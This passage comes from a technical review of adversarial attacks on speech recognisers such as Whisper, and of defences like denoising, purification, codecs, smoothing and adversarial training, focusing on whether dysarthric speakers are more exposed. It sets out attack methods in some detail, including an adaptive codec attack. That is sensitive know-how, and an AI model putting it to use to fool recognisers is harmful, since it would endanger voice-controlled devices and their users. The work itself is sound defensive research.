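Both adapted models recognise the word with the same confidence. Model A gives the dysarthric speaker a larger safe distance than the typical speaker. Model B leaves the dysarthric speaker with a smaller safe distance than before adaptation, although any test of ordinary accuracy would show a clear improvement.

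Also, $m/L$ is only a guaranteed minimum. A word with a smaller guarantee may still be harder to attack in practice, because no perturbation may reach the worst case. An attack called DeepFool replaces the guarantee with an estimate. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, describe how it works. It treats the scores as straight lines near the recording, which puts the nearest mistake at a distance of about

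$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|}$$

It moves the recording that far, recalculates, and repeats until the answer changes. For a recogniser with a fixed list of commands, a developer could run this on each user's recordings and compare the distances. Whole sentences are harder to analyse because they involve many linked decisions, and the weakest may fail at a much smaller distance than the average one.

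### Unfamiliar sounds

Dysarthric speech differs greatly from most training data, and Alsayegh and Masood note that spastic, flaccid, ataxic and other types of dysarthria distort speech in different ways. A recogniser trained on few such sounds may have learned scores that change erratically when the sounds change slightly, which would mean both a small lead and a high $L$.

Languages that are rare in a recogniser's training data offer a rough parallel to disordered speech. Multilingual Whisper models detect the language before transcribing, unless the user has set it. Olivier and Raj attacked only this detection step. They took 100 sentences in each of seven languages and tried to make Whisper medium detect English, Tagalog or Serbian, using 30 search steps and an SNR of 45 dB. For Armenian and Lithuanian, which make up little of Whisper's training data, WER rose above 100%. For Czech, Danish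 and Indonesian, it could reach 75% or more. For the best-represented languages, such as Italian and English, it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points.

Some of these figures are final error rates and others are increases, so comparing them directly may exaggerate how much more vulnerable unfamiliar speech is. The rarer languages presumably had higher error rates to begin with. The differences between languages were also smaller under a universal attack. One fixed perturbation at almost 40 dB, computed on ten sentences per language, raised WER by 20 to 40 points in all the languages.

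Armenian is only a loose parallel for dysarthric speech, because it also differs from English in its words and grammar, while dysarthric English differs mainly in its sounds. The parallel is closer for language detection. GPT-4o sometimes switched languages on severely dysarthric speech without any attack, which suggests that an attacker might need only a small perturbation. Setting the language manually bypasses detection and so prevents this particular attack.

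### Decoders that fill in the gaps

Because a decoder builds on its own earlier output, one mistake can lead to others. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), a study of black-box attacks, found that disturbing certain sounds, such as vowels, caused significantly more errors in the words that followed. Olivier and Raj found a related effect when they tried to make Whisper output a sentence they had chosen. The first piece of text was particularly hard to change, so they gave it double weight in the search.

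Disordered speech could help the attacker at both stages. The first word may have a smaller lead over the alternatives, and the blurred words after it provide less evidence to help the decoder recover from an error. But the decoder can also use context to recognize blurred words, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the sentence. Context lets a decoder guess the last word of "turn on the kitchen light", but not a surname or drug name.

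In Shah and colleagues' tests, CTC models resisted attacks better on average. This would make sense if language expectations were the main weakness, because CTC models contain less language knowledge. But two versions of the recogniser Parakeet, both with 1.1 billion parameters, were an exception. Attacks computed for each recording raised WER by 71.2 points for the CTC version and 69.1 points for the transducer version, which uses its own earlier output, so the type of output can't be the whole explanation.

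Another argument that disordered speech is easier to attack is that attacks and speech disorders can have similar effects. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (Dar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) associates adversarial perturbations with vowels that drift towards the middle of the mouth and with swapped consonants. Dysarthria also distorts vowels and blurs consonants, which suggests, but does not show, that dysarthric speech is already closer to being misrecognised.

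The experiment doesn't support that inference, because it provides very little evidence about whose speech is easiest to attack. Dar and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech, an old recogniser, using recordings of 109 native English speakers from a general speech collection. They mainly measured whether other software could still match the altered audio to the right speaker. It always could when the attacker's target was "yes", but one of the two matching models succeeded only 44% of the time when the target was a very long sentence. These targets were what the attacker wanted DeepSpeech to write, not what the speakers had said.

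### Accurate recognisers can be fragile

One argument against disordered speech being easier to attack is that a recogniser's accuracy without an attack poorly predicts its resistance to one. The main evidence comes from Shah and colleagues' Speech Robust Bench, which tested its models in 2024, so they are now old. Speech Robust Bench tested two attacks on clean recordings of English audiobooks, TED talks and Spanish audiobooks. One attack was computed for each recording, and the other was a universal attack computed on separate recordings. The table gives the average rise in WER across SNRs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB for five of the English recognisers.

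| Model | Training speech | Clean WER | Rise, per-recording attack | Rise, universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary 1B | 85,000 hours | 6.0% | 61.7 points | 14.8 points |
| Whisper large-v2 | 680,000 hours | 8.0% | 53.6 points | 6.2 points |
| HuBERT XL | 60,000 hours | 8.4% | 36.8 points | 13.9 points |
| Whisper base | 680,000 hours | 9.6% | 88.5 points | 2.7 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 960 hours | 9.7% | 31.1 points | 16.6 points |

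Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 large are almost equally accurate on clean speech. The per-recording attack did nearly three times as much damage to Whisper base as to wav2vec 2.0, while the universal attack did six times as much damage to wav2vec 2.0 as to Whisper base. Calling either model more robust is therefore meaningless without naming the attack, and the same may well apply to comparisons between groups of speakers.

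Models that cope well with unfamiliar speech do not necessarily resist attacks better either. Accented speech harmed wav2vec 2.0 large more than five times as much as Whisper large-v2, on a scale adjusted for recording quality, yet wav2vec 2.0 resisted the per-recording attack better. More accurate models tended to resist attacks better, but Shah and colleagues found this link much weaker than the one between accuracy and resistance to noise and other ordinary distortions. More training data had only a minor effect.

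The link is clearer among models of the same design. When Olivier and Raj attacked the multilingual Whisper models at 40 dB, WER fell steadily as model size increased, from 96% for the smallest model to 34% for the largest. This gives developers who have chosen Whisper a reason to prefer a larger version.

These results are weaker evidence against greater fragility than they seem, because they compare different models on the same speech, while the question about disordered speech concerns different speakers on the same model. Two models can have similar leads but very different values of $L$, which would explain why accuracy predicts so little. Two speakers who use the same model at least share its weights, so differences in their leads may matter more.

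Disordered speech may be easier to attack on some recognisers than on others. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found in *SoK* that attacks computed for one system almost never worked on another, which suggests that those attacks exploited quirks of a particular model. If so, a group of speakers that is easier to attack on Whisper is not necessarily easier to attack on wav2vec 2.0. Attacks on adapted copies of public models later succeeded, which suggests that a result might carry over better between recognisers with the same base model.

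### After adaptation

Adaptation should widen the leads, because the training loss keeps rewarding a higher score for the correct word even after that word ranks first. This pushes the model to become more confident as well as more accurate. Raja and colleagues showed how far adaptation can reduce errors, but they measured only accuracy. The effect on $L$ is unknown. Training on an hour or two of one person's speech might teach the model to ignore irrelevant variation in that person's voice, or it might fit the model so closely to those recordings that small changes in the audio affect its scores more.

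Transferred attacks succeeded on recognisers adapted to Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which suggests that confidence alone is not a reliable guide to vulnerability. Nafez and colleagues also examined Polish models that they had trained to resist such attacks, and found that the recordings with the most errors under attack tended to be those whose internal vectors had moved furthest from their positions on clean audio. This fits the margin argument, in which damage depends on both the model's initial confidence and how strongly it reacts to a perturbation.

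A builder could check for this by measuring both quantities on the same recordings before and after adaptation. If the leads grow and the internal vectors move no further than before under an equally strong attack, adaptation has probably made the user safer. If the leads and the movement both grow, the builder would have to measure the error rate under attack to know whether the user is safer.

### Fewer commands, fewer mistakes

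A device that accepts only a set $S$ of commands has fewer wrong answers to choose from. The lead that matters is then the correct command's score $s_y$ minus the best score among the other commands:

$$m_S = s_y - \max_{k \in S,\; k \ne y} s_k$$

Removing candidates can't reduce this lead and may increase it. If "stop" beats "top" by 0.8 and "forward" by 3, leaving "top" out of the command list raises the lead from 0.8 to 3. With the same $L$, the safe distance is almost four times as large. This should help people with disordered speech most, because blurred consonants make similar words hard to tell apart, and the builder can choose commands that differ clearly when that user says them.

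Limiting a recogniser to a short list of words does not necessarily make it secure or accurate. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) made a small-vocabulary speech classifier give an answer of their choice in 87% of attempts, without access to its parameters. They changed only the least significant bits of some of the audio samples, and in 89% of cases the noise did not change listeners' perception. With only digits to recognise, the system of Woszczyk and colleagues reached 65% accuracy, which they counted as satisfactory, for just 11 of 15 dysarthric speakers.

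A short list can also make the remaining mistakes more harmful. In ordinary transcription, an attack on "stop" might produce "stork", which a wheelchair would ignore. If the recogniser must choose one of five driving commands, the same attack might produce "forward". The list therefore needs a "none of these" option, which reduces the extra lead because the correct command must now outscore that option too.

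### Tests on other groups

Comparisons between languages are more relevant to disordered speech when one model handles both languages. In Speech Robust Bench, Canary had a clean WER of 3.2% in Spanish and 6.0% in English, but the per-recording attack raised its WER by 84 points in Spanish and 62 in English. Whisper large-v2 also had a lower clean WER in Spanish (5.8% against 8.0%) and a larger increase under attack (65 points against 54). English makes up about two thirds of Whisper's training speech, so an attack may do more damage to speech that is less common in the training data, even when clean accuracy shows no disadvantage. However, the Spanish recordings were all audiobooks, while the English results are averages over audiobooks and TED talks.

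*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) compares versions of DeepSpeech trained on English and on German. The German version was easier to fool with an ordinary gradient attack. The difference disappeared when the attack also hid its perturbation beneath louder parts of the speech, where people are less likely to hear it. Each language had its own model and training data, so the result is weak evidence about the speech itself, but it is another case where a gap between groups depended on the attack.

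Shah and colleagues also compared women and men, using the measure

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{women}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{men}}}$$

A value of 1 means women's WER is twice as high as men's, and a negative value means men's is higher. The paper states at one point that most models are less robust for women, but its detailed results are mixed. On average, the models did worse for women on the English and Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and recorded meetings. Attacks raised Whisper large-v2's error much more for women than for men on the English audiobooks.

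This measure does not isolate the effect of an attack well. Suppose women start at 4% and men at 2%, and an attack adds 40 points to each. The attack harms both groups equally in absolute terms, but the measure falls from 1 to 0.07, as if the difference had nearly disappeared. The samples are also small, with 40 speakers in the English audiobooks and 16 in the TED talks.

The 2024 study of emotion recognition by Facchinetti and colleagues seems at first to suggest that speech is harder to attack when a model recognises it less accurately. They trained networks of the same design to recognise five emotions in acted German, Italian and English speech, then ran seven attacks on the spectrograms. Before the attacks, the German network was more accurate for women (91.8% against 89.5%), the Italian network was more accurate for men (89.3% against 85.2%), and the English network was 91.1% accurate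 for both. The better-recognised gender had the lower accuracy under three of the five white-box attacks in German and four of the five in Italian.

But those white-box attacks cut accuracy in German and Italian to between 1% and 12%, which left little room for a difference between women and men, and most of the differences were only one to four points. Under the two black-box attacks, the better-recognised gender did better in both languages. Across all seven attacks and both languages, that gender did worse in 7 of 14 comparisons.

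The black-box attack that changed only a few points in each spectrogram is the most informative because it left much more accuracy intact than the others. In German, accuracy fell by 32 points for women and 44 for men. In Italian, it fell by 51 points for women and 50 for men. The better-recognised gender lost less accuracy in both languages, though the difference was negligible in Italian. There were only ten German actors and six Italian ones, too few to establish a reliable pattern.

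Accents are the closest available comparison because, like dysarthria, they change how familiar words sound. In Parekh's test, accents with higher error on clean audio generally lost more accuracy under attack in absolute terms, though the order could change if the loss were measured in relative terms.

The table below rates how strongly each comparison supports the inference that disordered speech is easier to attack. A comparison rates higher if it tests attacks on transcription, uses one model for all groups, and covers groups that pronounce the same language differently.

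| Comparison | Attacks transcription | Same model for all groups | Same language, different pronunciation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven English accents (Parekh) | yes | yes | yes | moderate |
| common and rare languages (Olivier and Raj) | through the language guess | yes | no | weak |
| Spanish and English (Shah and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | weak |
| German and English (*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*) | yes | no | no | very weak |
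| women and men (Shah and colleagues) | yes | yes | partly | none either way |
| women and men, emotion recognition (Facchinetti and colleagues) | no | yes, within each language | partly | none either way |

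## Do audio cleaning and robust training carry over?

A defence can process the audio before recognition to destroy the perturbation, or train the recogniser to transcribe correctly despite it. Researchers developed almost all of these methods on typical speech. For disordered speech, they have measured how much denoising harms recognition when there is no attack, but apparently not how well any defence protects transcripts against one.

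Protection also depends on what the attacker knows. In the easier test, the attacker computes a perturbation for the undefended recogniser, and the researchers then add a defence that the attacker never saw. An adaptive attack targets the recogniser and the defence together. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) notes that strong or adaptive attacks have broken the vast majority of published defences, so success in the easier test is, by itself, weak evidence that a defence works.

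### Denoising

A denoiser estimates which part of a recording is noise and removes it. A learned denoiser bases this estimate on the speech in its training data, so it may treat a breathy voice or a very weak consonant as noise.

De Groot and colleagues tried three denoisers on UASpeech and TORGO recordings before transcribing them with Whisper-Turbo. Noisereduce, a simple signal-processing method first used on animal calls, removes steady background noise. SGMSE, a diffusion model, generates clean speech from the noisy recording in many small steps, but it sometimes adds breathing or voice-like sounds. StoRM reduces this problem by first estimating the clean speech and then using that estimate to guide the diffusion. The table shows the CER of the unadapted recogniser.

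| | UASpeech words, typical | UASpeech words, dysarthric | TORGO words, typical | TORGO words, dysarthric | TORGO sentences, typical | TORGO sentences, dysarthric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no denoising | 9.3% | 165.2% | 18.2% | 85.6% | 1.3% | 22.7% |
| Noisereduce | 9.9% | 104.5% | 16.8% | 77.2% | 1.4% | 38.2% |
| StoRM | 10.5% | 115.2% | 24.5% | 89.7% | 1.6% | 40.1% |
| SGMSE | 11.2% | 133.6% | 17.9% | 83.1% | 1.6% | 40.9% |

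On sentences, every denoiser raised the character error rate by more than 15 points for the dysarthric speakers but by at most 0.3 points for the typical speakers. A developer who tested only typical speakers would conclude that denoising barely affects accuracy.

On single words, denoising helped dysarthric speakers in five of six cases. The largest improvement, from an error rate of 165% to 105%, may mostly reflect less invented text, with few additional words recognised. UASpeech's dysarthric recordings also have more background noise than its healthy ones, so Noisereduce may have repaired a recording flaw that a user with a decent microphone wouldn't have.

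De Groot and colleagues suggest that denoising makes weak sounds easier to distinguish in isolated words, while Whisper's language modeling matters more in sentences. That would explain why denoising didn't help with sentences, but not why it made recognition so much worse. Perhaps the denoisers removed faint sounds and the decoder filled the gaps with plausible words.

Whisper was also fine-tuned on the denoised speech, which is a more favorable test of the denoisers. On TORGO, dysarthric speakers' CER was 19.3% without denoising and between 19.9% and 23.4% with it. CER rose most for severe speakers, from 30.0% to between 31.3% and 38.4%. For mild speakers, SGMSE lowered CER slightly, from 5.9% to 5.3%. Similarly, on UASpeech, StoRM helped the most intelligible speakers slightly, but every denoiser made recognition worse for the least intelligible.

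Listeners nevertheless preferred the denoised recordings. For the least intelligible UASpeech speakers, SGMSE raised the average quality rating from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, but it also raised the CER after fine-tuning from 64.4% to 70.7%. A carer may be right that the cleaned audio sounds better, but that doesn't mean the recogniser will transcribe it more accurately. The experiment included no attacks, so it can't show whether denoising protects against them.

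Denoising can also worsen recognition of typical speech. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) applied a denoiser called MetricGAN+ to 500 mock medical consultations, with and without added noise. Errors increased for all four recognisers in all ten conditions. With hospital noise at an SNR of 10 dB, denoising raised Whisper large-v3's error rate from 8.8% to 25.8%. The test comes from EkaCare, which built one of the four recognisers, but the result holds for the other three. Chondhekar and colleagues also note that operating systems often apply noise suppression by default. This may already be causing recognition errors for a user with dysarthria, so the builder should compare the processed audio with unprocessed audio from the same microphone.

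A cruder filter, the low-pass filter, removes everything above a chosen frequency. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) proposes it as a defence against attacks that suppress Whisper's output. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that it reduced Whisper-small's WER under a muting sound from 99.5% to 7.5%, but raised WER on unattacked audiobooks from 4.8% to 6.5%. Its effect on dysarthric speech is unknown, but sounds such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy at high frequencies, and less filtering is needed to remove them when a speaker already produces them weakly.

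### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model can also remove a perturbation by first burying it in noise. *AudioPure*, the method described in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), adds a small amount of random noise to the recording and then uses the model to reconstruct clean speech. After $n$ steps of added noise, the recording $x$ has become

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z$$

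where $z$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_n$ starts near 1 and shrinks with each step. The method assumes that the noise hides the perturbation but leaves enough speech for the model to reconstruct. It also assumes that the model's idea of clean speech fits the person talking.

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested purification on 900 sentences from Common Voice, using the older recogniser DeepSpeech. Their attack tried to make each sentence come out as a chosen one, such as "open all doors". These are the results for the longest sentences:

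| Steps of added noise | Attacker's exact sentence appears | CER without attack | CER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.3% | 13.9% | 75.3% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 26.0% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 35.2% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 52.5% | 55.6% |

Kühne and colleagues call two steps a complete defence, which is true only in the sense that the attacker's sentence never appeared. That would be a gain for a voice-controlled door lock but not for dictation, because 60% of the characters were still wrong under attack and the error on unattacked speech had more than doubled. The attack also was not designed to get past the purifier, so the result doesn't show whether the defence would stop an adaptive attacker.

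The noise in this set-up has a fixed size, which puts quiet speakers at a disadvantage. With Kühne and colleagues' settings, two steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. This noise is 15 dB below speech with an average (RMS) amplitude of 0.1, but only 9 dB below speech with half that amplitude. Raising the volume before adding the noise would help a uniformly quiet speaker. It would help less with a voice that fades towards the end of each phrase, because the last words would still be closer to the noise level than the first.

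Audio cleaning reduces accuracy more for some recognisers than for others. In Liao and colleagues' tests, AudioPure raised Whisper-small's WER on unattacked English from only 4.8% to 6.2%. On Mandarin, they report that CER rose from 6.3% to 27.7%. The 27.7% may be a mistake, because they report a CER of 6.0% for purified Mandarin audio with a muting attack, and attacked speech should not be so much easier to transcribe than clean speech. If the figure is correct, the cleaner may be failing on unfamiliar speech.

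Purification also takes time. On a consumer graphics card, one step added about half a second of processing time for recordings of one to two seconds, and five steps added 1.4 seconds. Even half a second is probably too long for a command that stops a wheelchair, though it may be acceptable for one that turns on a light.

The obvious remedy would be to train a purifier on disordered speech, and the training goal would matter too. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) shows that a purifier meant to preserve words can erase the subtle traces that identify synthetic speech. A purifier trained to produce typical speech might likewise erase the small differences between a dysarthric speaker's "t" and "d".

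Learning those differences is hard. Pollio San Pedro, Perrotin and Hueber (2026), in *Enhancing Pathological Speech through Articulatory Bottlenecks*, trained a system to correct articulation, first on artificially dysarthric speech and then on real recordings. It improved the artificial speech but had limited success with real dysarthric speech. Their goal was clearer speech, not security, but the result suggests that testing a purifier on simulated dysarthria alone is not enough.

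### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses speech with a neural network. Its encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a vector $r_1$. The codec then approximates this vector with entries from a series of fixed lists, called codebooks. If $Q_k$ picks the closest entry in the $k$-th codebook, what is left for the next one is

$$r_{k+1} = r_k - Q_k(r_k)$$

A decoder rebuilds the audio from the sum of the chosen entries. A perturbation too small to change any choice disappears. The codebooks come from training data, however, so an unusual vowel may be replaced by the nearest common one. Adding codebooks reduces this rounding but also preserves more of the perturbation.

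*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tested three codecs on English audiobooks, with no disordered speech. The table shows WER under an attack that did not account for the codec. Without an attack or a codec, WER was 5.3% for Whisper base and 3.9% for wav2vec 2.0.

| Processing before recognition | Whisper base | wav2vec 2.0 base |
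|---|---|---|
| none | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs did far better than ordinary compression. For wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus made the transcripts worse than the attack alone had.

An adaptive attack on a codec gets a zero gradient almost everywhere, because moving a vector slightly usually leaves the closest entry unchanged. The usual workaround is to compute the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged. With a perturbation limit five times as large as in the table, this attack raised Whisper's WER to only about 7% with any of the three codecs in place. An ordinary attack with the same limit raised it to 77% when there was no codec.

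Prescott and colleagues found that the codecs looked so strong because the attack was weak. It had barely increased the loss it was supposed to maximise. They therefore built a better one, SoftVQ-PGD, which replaces the choice of a single entry with a weighted mixture of all entries $e_j$ in the codebook:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(-\|r-e_i\|^2/\tau)}$$

When $\tau$ is large, the mixture changes smoothly, which gives the attacker a usable gradient. Lowering $\tau$ during the search brings the mixture close to the codec's real choices. This attack caused substantially more errors than the other two when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. Prescott and colleagues did not tune it for each codec, so an attacker who did could probably cause even more errors.

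The best number of codebooks can depend on whether the attack accounts for the codec. When the attack ignored the codec, a moderate number often worked best, because using too few damaged the speech and using too many preserved the perturbation. Under SoftVQ-PGD, which adapts to the codec, errors often fell or levelled off as codebooks were added, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. A builder who wants a codec for a user with dysarthria should therefore start with many codebooks, which keep more of the person's own sounds, and reduce the number only if an adaptive test shows a benefit.

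### Smoothing with added noise

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to several copies of a recording, transcribes each copy and combines the results by vote. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, it makes the clean and attacked recordings almost indistinguishable, so their transcripts should be similar. The recogniser must therefore cope with a lot of noise.

Voting on whole sentences doesn't work for transcription, because when Olivier and Raj transcribed 100 noisy copies of a recording, they typically got 100 different sentences. They switched to ROVER, an older method that aligns the transcripts and votes word by word, and used 16 copies. Some versions of their defence retrained the recogniser on noisy speech, while others left it unchanged and filtered out part of the noise.

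The tests of these versions used 100 audiobook utterances and an attack that took the defence into account. The attack searched for the quietest perturbation that could make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. A lower SNR in the table means the attack needed a louder perturbation relative to the speech, so the defence worked better.

| DeepSpeech2 with | WER without attack | SNR of the successful attack |
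|---|---|---|
| no defence | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| smoothing, retrained, less noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| smoothing, retrained, more noise | 14% | 8 dB |
| smoothing, filter only, less noise | 17% | 10 dB |
| smoothing, filter only, more noise | 31% | 5 dB |

Of the cleaning methods discussed here, smoothing has the best evidence under adaptive attack. The results are more reliable for the retrained versions, because the attack on the others treated the filter as if it left the audio unchanged, a shortcut that later proved too weak against codecs.

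The noise could greatly reduce accuracy on disordered speech. For most utterances, it was only 7 to 14 dB below the speech, and the gap would be smaller for a quiet speaker. Without retraining, noise at the higher level raised DeepSpeech2's WER from 9.7% to 63% even on typical speech. Retraining on audiobooks fixed most of that problem, but a builder would need to repeat it with noisy copies of the user's recordings and measure how many words are still recognized correctly.

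Smoothing can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, with probability $p$ above one half, the transcript of a noisy copy stays within some chosen WER of a given sentence. Olivier and Raj prove that this remains true more than half of the time for every perturbation smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Take a five-second recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, sampled 16,000 times a second, and $\sigma = 0.02$. If $p$ is 0.9, the guarantee covers perturbations at an SNR above about 61 dB. If $p$ is 0.6, it covers only those above 75 dB, and at 0.5 there is no guarantee at all. Speakers whose transcripts change a lot when noise is added would get the weakest guarantees. Even for typical speech the guarantee is hard to use, because establishing $p$ takes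 thousands of runs of the recogniser.

### An attack without added noise

Most of these methods treat an attack as a faint signal added to the speech. Liao and colleagues designed an attack that instead generates a new recording of the same sentence, with the perturbation as part of the speech. They used one network, WavLM, to turn the original recording into features that describe its sounds, altered those features slightly, and used a second network, a vocoder, to turn them back into audio.

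The attack was computed on the public Whisper-small, without using information about the defences. The table gives WER on English audiobooks for several attacks and defences. Its adversarial training column covers four versions of that defence. VMI-FGSM is an attack designed to transfer between models.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
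| none | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| muting sound | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| altered features | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% | 70.9% |

None of these defences did much against the altered features. Yet ten volunteers who transcribed the attacked recordings had a WER of only 5.5%, and in 86% of pairs they could not tell the attacked version from the original.

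The attack replaces the whole recording, so it only works if the attacker has the finished audio. It still worked, with a WER of 78%, when Liao and colleagues played the altered recordings through a loudspeaker, but nobody was speaking live. It therefore threatens uploaded dictation much more than voice commands at home.

Testing this attack on disordered speech would require, as an extra control, recordings that were converted to features and back but not attacked. On audiobook speech, this conversion alone gave a WER of 6.6%, so it did little damage, but it might change a dysarthric speaker's words considerably. Without the control, the attack's measured success would include the vocoder's errors.

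### Training on attacked speech

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. With $\theta$ for the recogniser's weights, it looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

At each training step, the computer first searches for a perturbation that raises the loss on the current recordings, then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed recordings. With ten search steps, this takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, reduced the computation by using a single search step. Their goal was better recognition in noise. Combined with a teacher model, the method lowered WER by a relative 23% on a standard noise test.

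In Liao and colleagues' tests, adversarial training almost neutralised projected gradient descent attacks on Whisper-small and worsened its performance on clean audiobooks by only about one percentage point. It helped far less against VMI-FGSM and hardly at all against altered features, so its benefit depends on how closely the real attack resembles the ones used in training.

Training on ordinary noise takes less computation than adversarial training. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four kinds of recogniser with and without background noise, echoes and changes of speed. The added noise improved both recognition in noise and resistance to attacks. The speed changes could be a problem for speakers with unusual speech rhythm, but developers can leave them out.

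### Why small datasets make it harder

A recogniser can learn to resist attacks on its training recordings but still fail against attacks on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, for a simple case, avoiding this failure can take far more training examples than achieving ordinary accuracy.

In their model there are two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example consists of $d$ numbers drawn from a bell-shaped cloud around the centre of its class:

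$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\| \approx \sqrt d, \qquad \sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$$

The clouds overlap, but if the constant $c_1$ is small enough, a single labelled example is very likely to yield a classifier with at most 1% error. Now let an attacker change each of the $d$ numbers by up to $\varepsilon$, and let the centre $\theta$ be random. If the number of training examples is

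$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

then every possible learning method has an expected error under attack of at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$, which is practically a coin toss. For perturbations up to a fixed limit, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is enough, so the bound is nearly exact. The proof needs only one perturbation per class, so it also covers attackers who use a fixed sound and never adapt it to the recording.

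The theorem does not give the number of hours of speech a recogniser needs. Its constants are unspecified, speech doesn't form two round clouds, and the theorem's learner starts from nothing, whereas a personal recogniser starts from a model trained on thousands of hours. The result also depends on the kind of data. In a second example from Schmidt and colleagues, the inputs are made of plus and minus ones, and rounding each number removes the need for extra data.

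Their experiments on photographs show the same problem in real networks. On the CIFAR10 image collection, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 87% of new images, but only 47% when they were attacked. Its accuracy on attacked images from its own training set was about 50 points higher than on attacked new images.

Training on more ordinary speech is not a substitute for robust training. Training on 1,000 hours of unattacked Polish speech barely weakened transferred attacks, and Nafez and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability is fundamental rather than a result of too little data. However, their experiment doesn't show what 1,000 hours of adversarial training would achieve.

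The only test of adversarial training on disordered speech discussed here involved detecting a disorder, not transcribing speech. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Automatic Pathological Speech Detection Approaches*, attacked two systems that decide whether a speaker has Parkinson's disease. The data came from 50 Spanish speakers with the disease and 50 without, with an average of 55 seconds of speech each. Without an attack, a small convolutional network classified 76.6% of speakers correctly, and a system built on wav2vec 2.0 classified 82.6% correctly. At an SNR of 60 dB, where standard quality measures indicated that the perturbation was inaudible, both systems' accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

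Amiri and Kodrasi then trained the convolutional network on perturbations at 60 dB. Its accuracy under attack rose but remained very low, and its accuracy on clean speech fell. Training on noisy speech did not help either. With six kinds of noise, the network classified 65% to 71% of speakers correctly before the attack and 0.2% to 3.4% during it. This contrasts with Pizzi and colleagues' positive result for transcription.

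Amiri and Kodrasi list small datasets, wrong labels and a network that was too weak as possible causes. Dataset size is relevant to personal recognisers because each training run used about 74 minutes of speech, in the range of what one user might record. But a detector makes a single yes-or-no decision and may rely on superficial cues. The perturbations had most of their energy at high frequencies, where speech carries less information, so Amiri and Kodrasi suspected that the networks had learned irrelevant features. A recogniser has to learn the sounds of words, so its training might turn out better.

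### Known and unknown users

Richards and colleagues studied whom adversarial training protects. They trained small networks to recognise single words from two datasets, using 40 configurations per dataset that varied the amounts of adversarial training and added noise. AudioMNIST contains digits spoken by 60 people, all of whom appear in both the training and the test data. The Common Voice recordings contain 13 words, and their test speakers are not known in advance.

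Adversarial training was associated with smaller gaps between accents and between age groups when the users were known. With unknown users, it was associated with larger gaps between accents, genders and especially age groups. Richards and colleagues conclude that adversarial training suits a small set of known users, and give models trained for one user as an example. For a large, open group, they recommend training on noise instead.

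The evidence for both recommendations is weaker than it seems. A gap can shrink because a system works badly for everyone. Richards and colleagues excluded models that did no better than chance, but the remaining digit models with the ordinary design had an average clean accuracy of 60%, and the listed results include adversarially trained models at 13%, 20% and 28%. The datasets also differ in size, vocabulary and balance, so familiarity with the users may not explain the opposite results.

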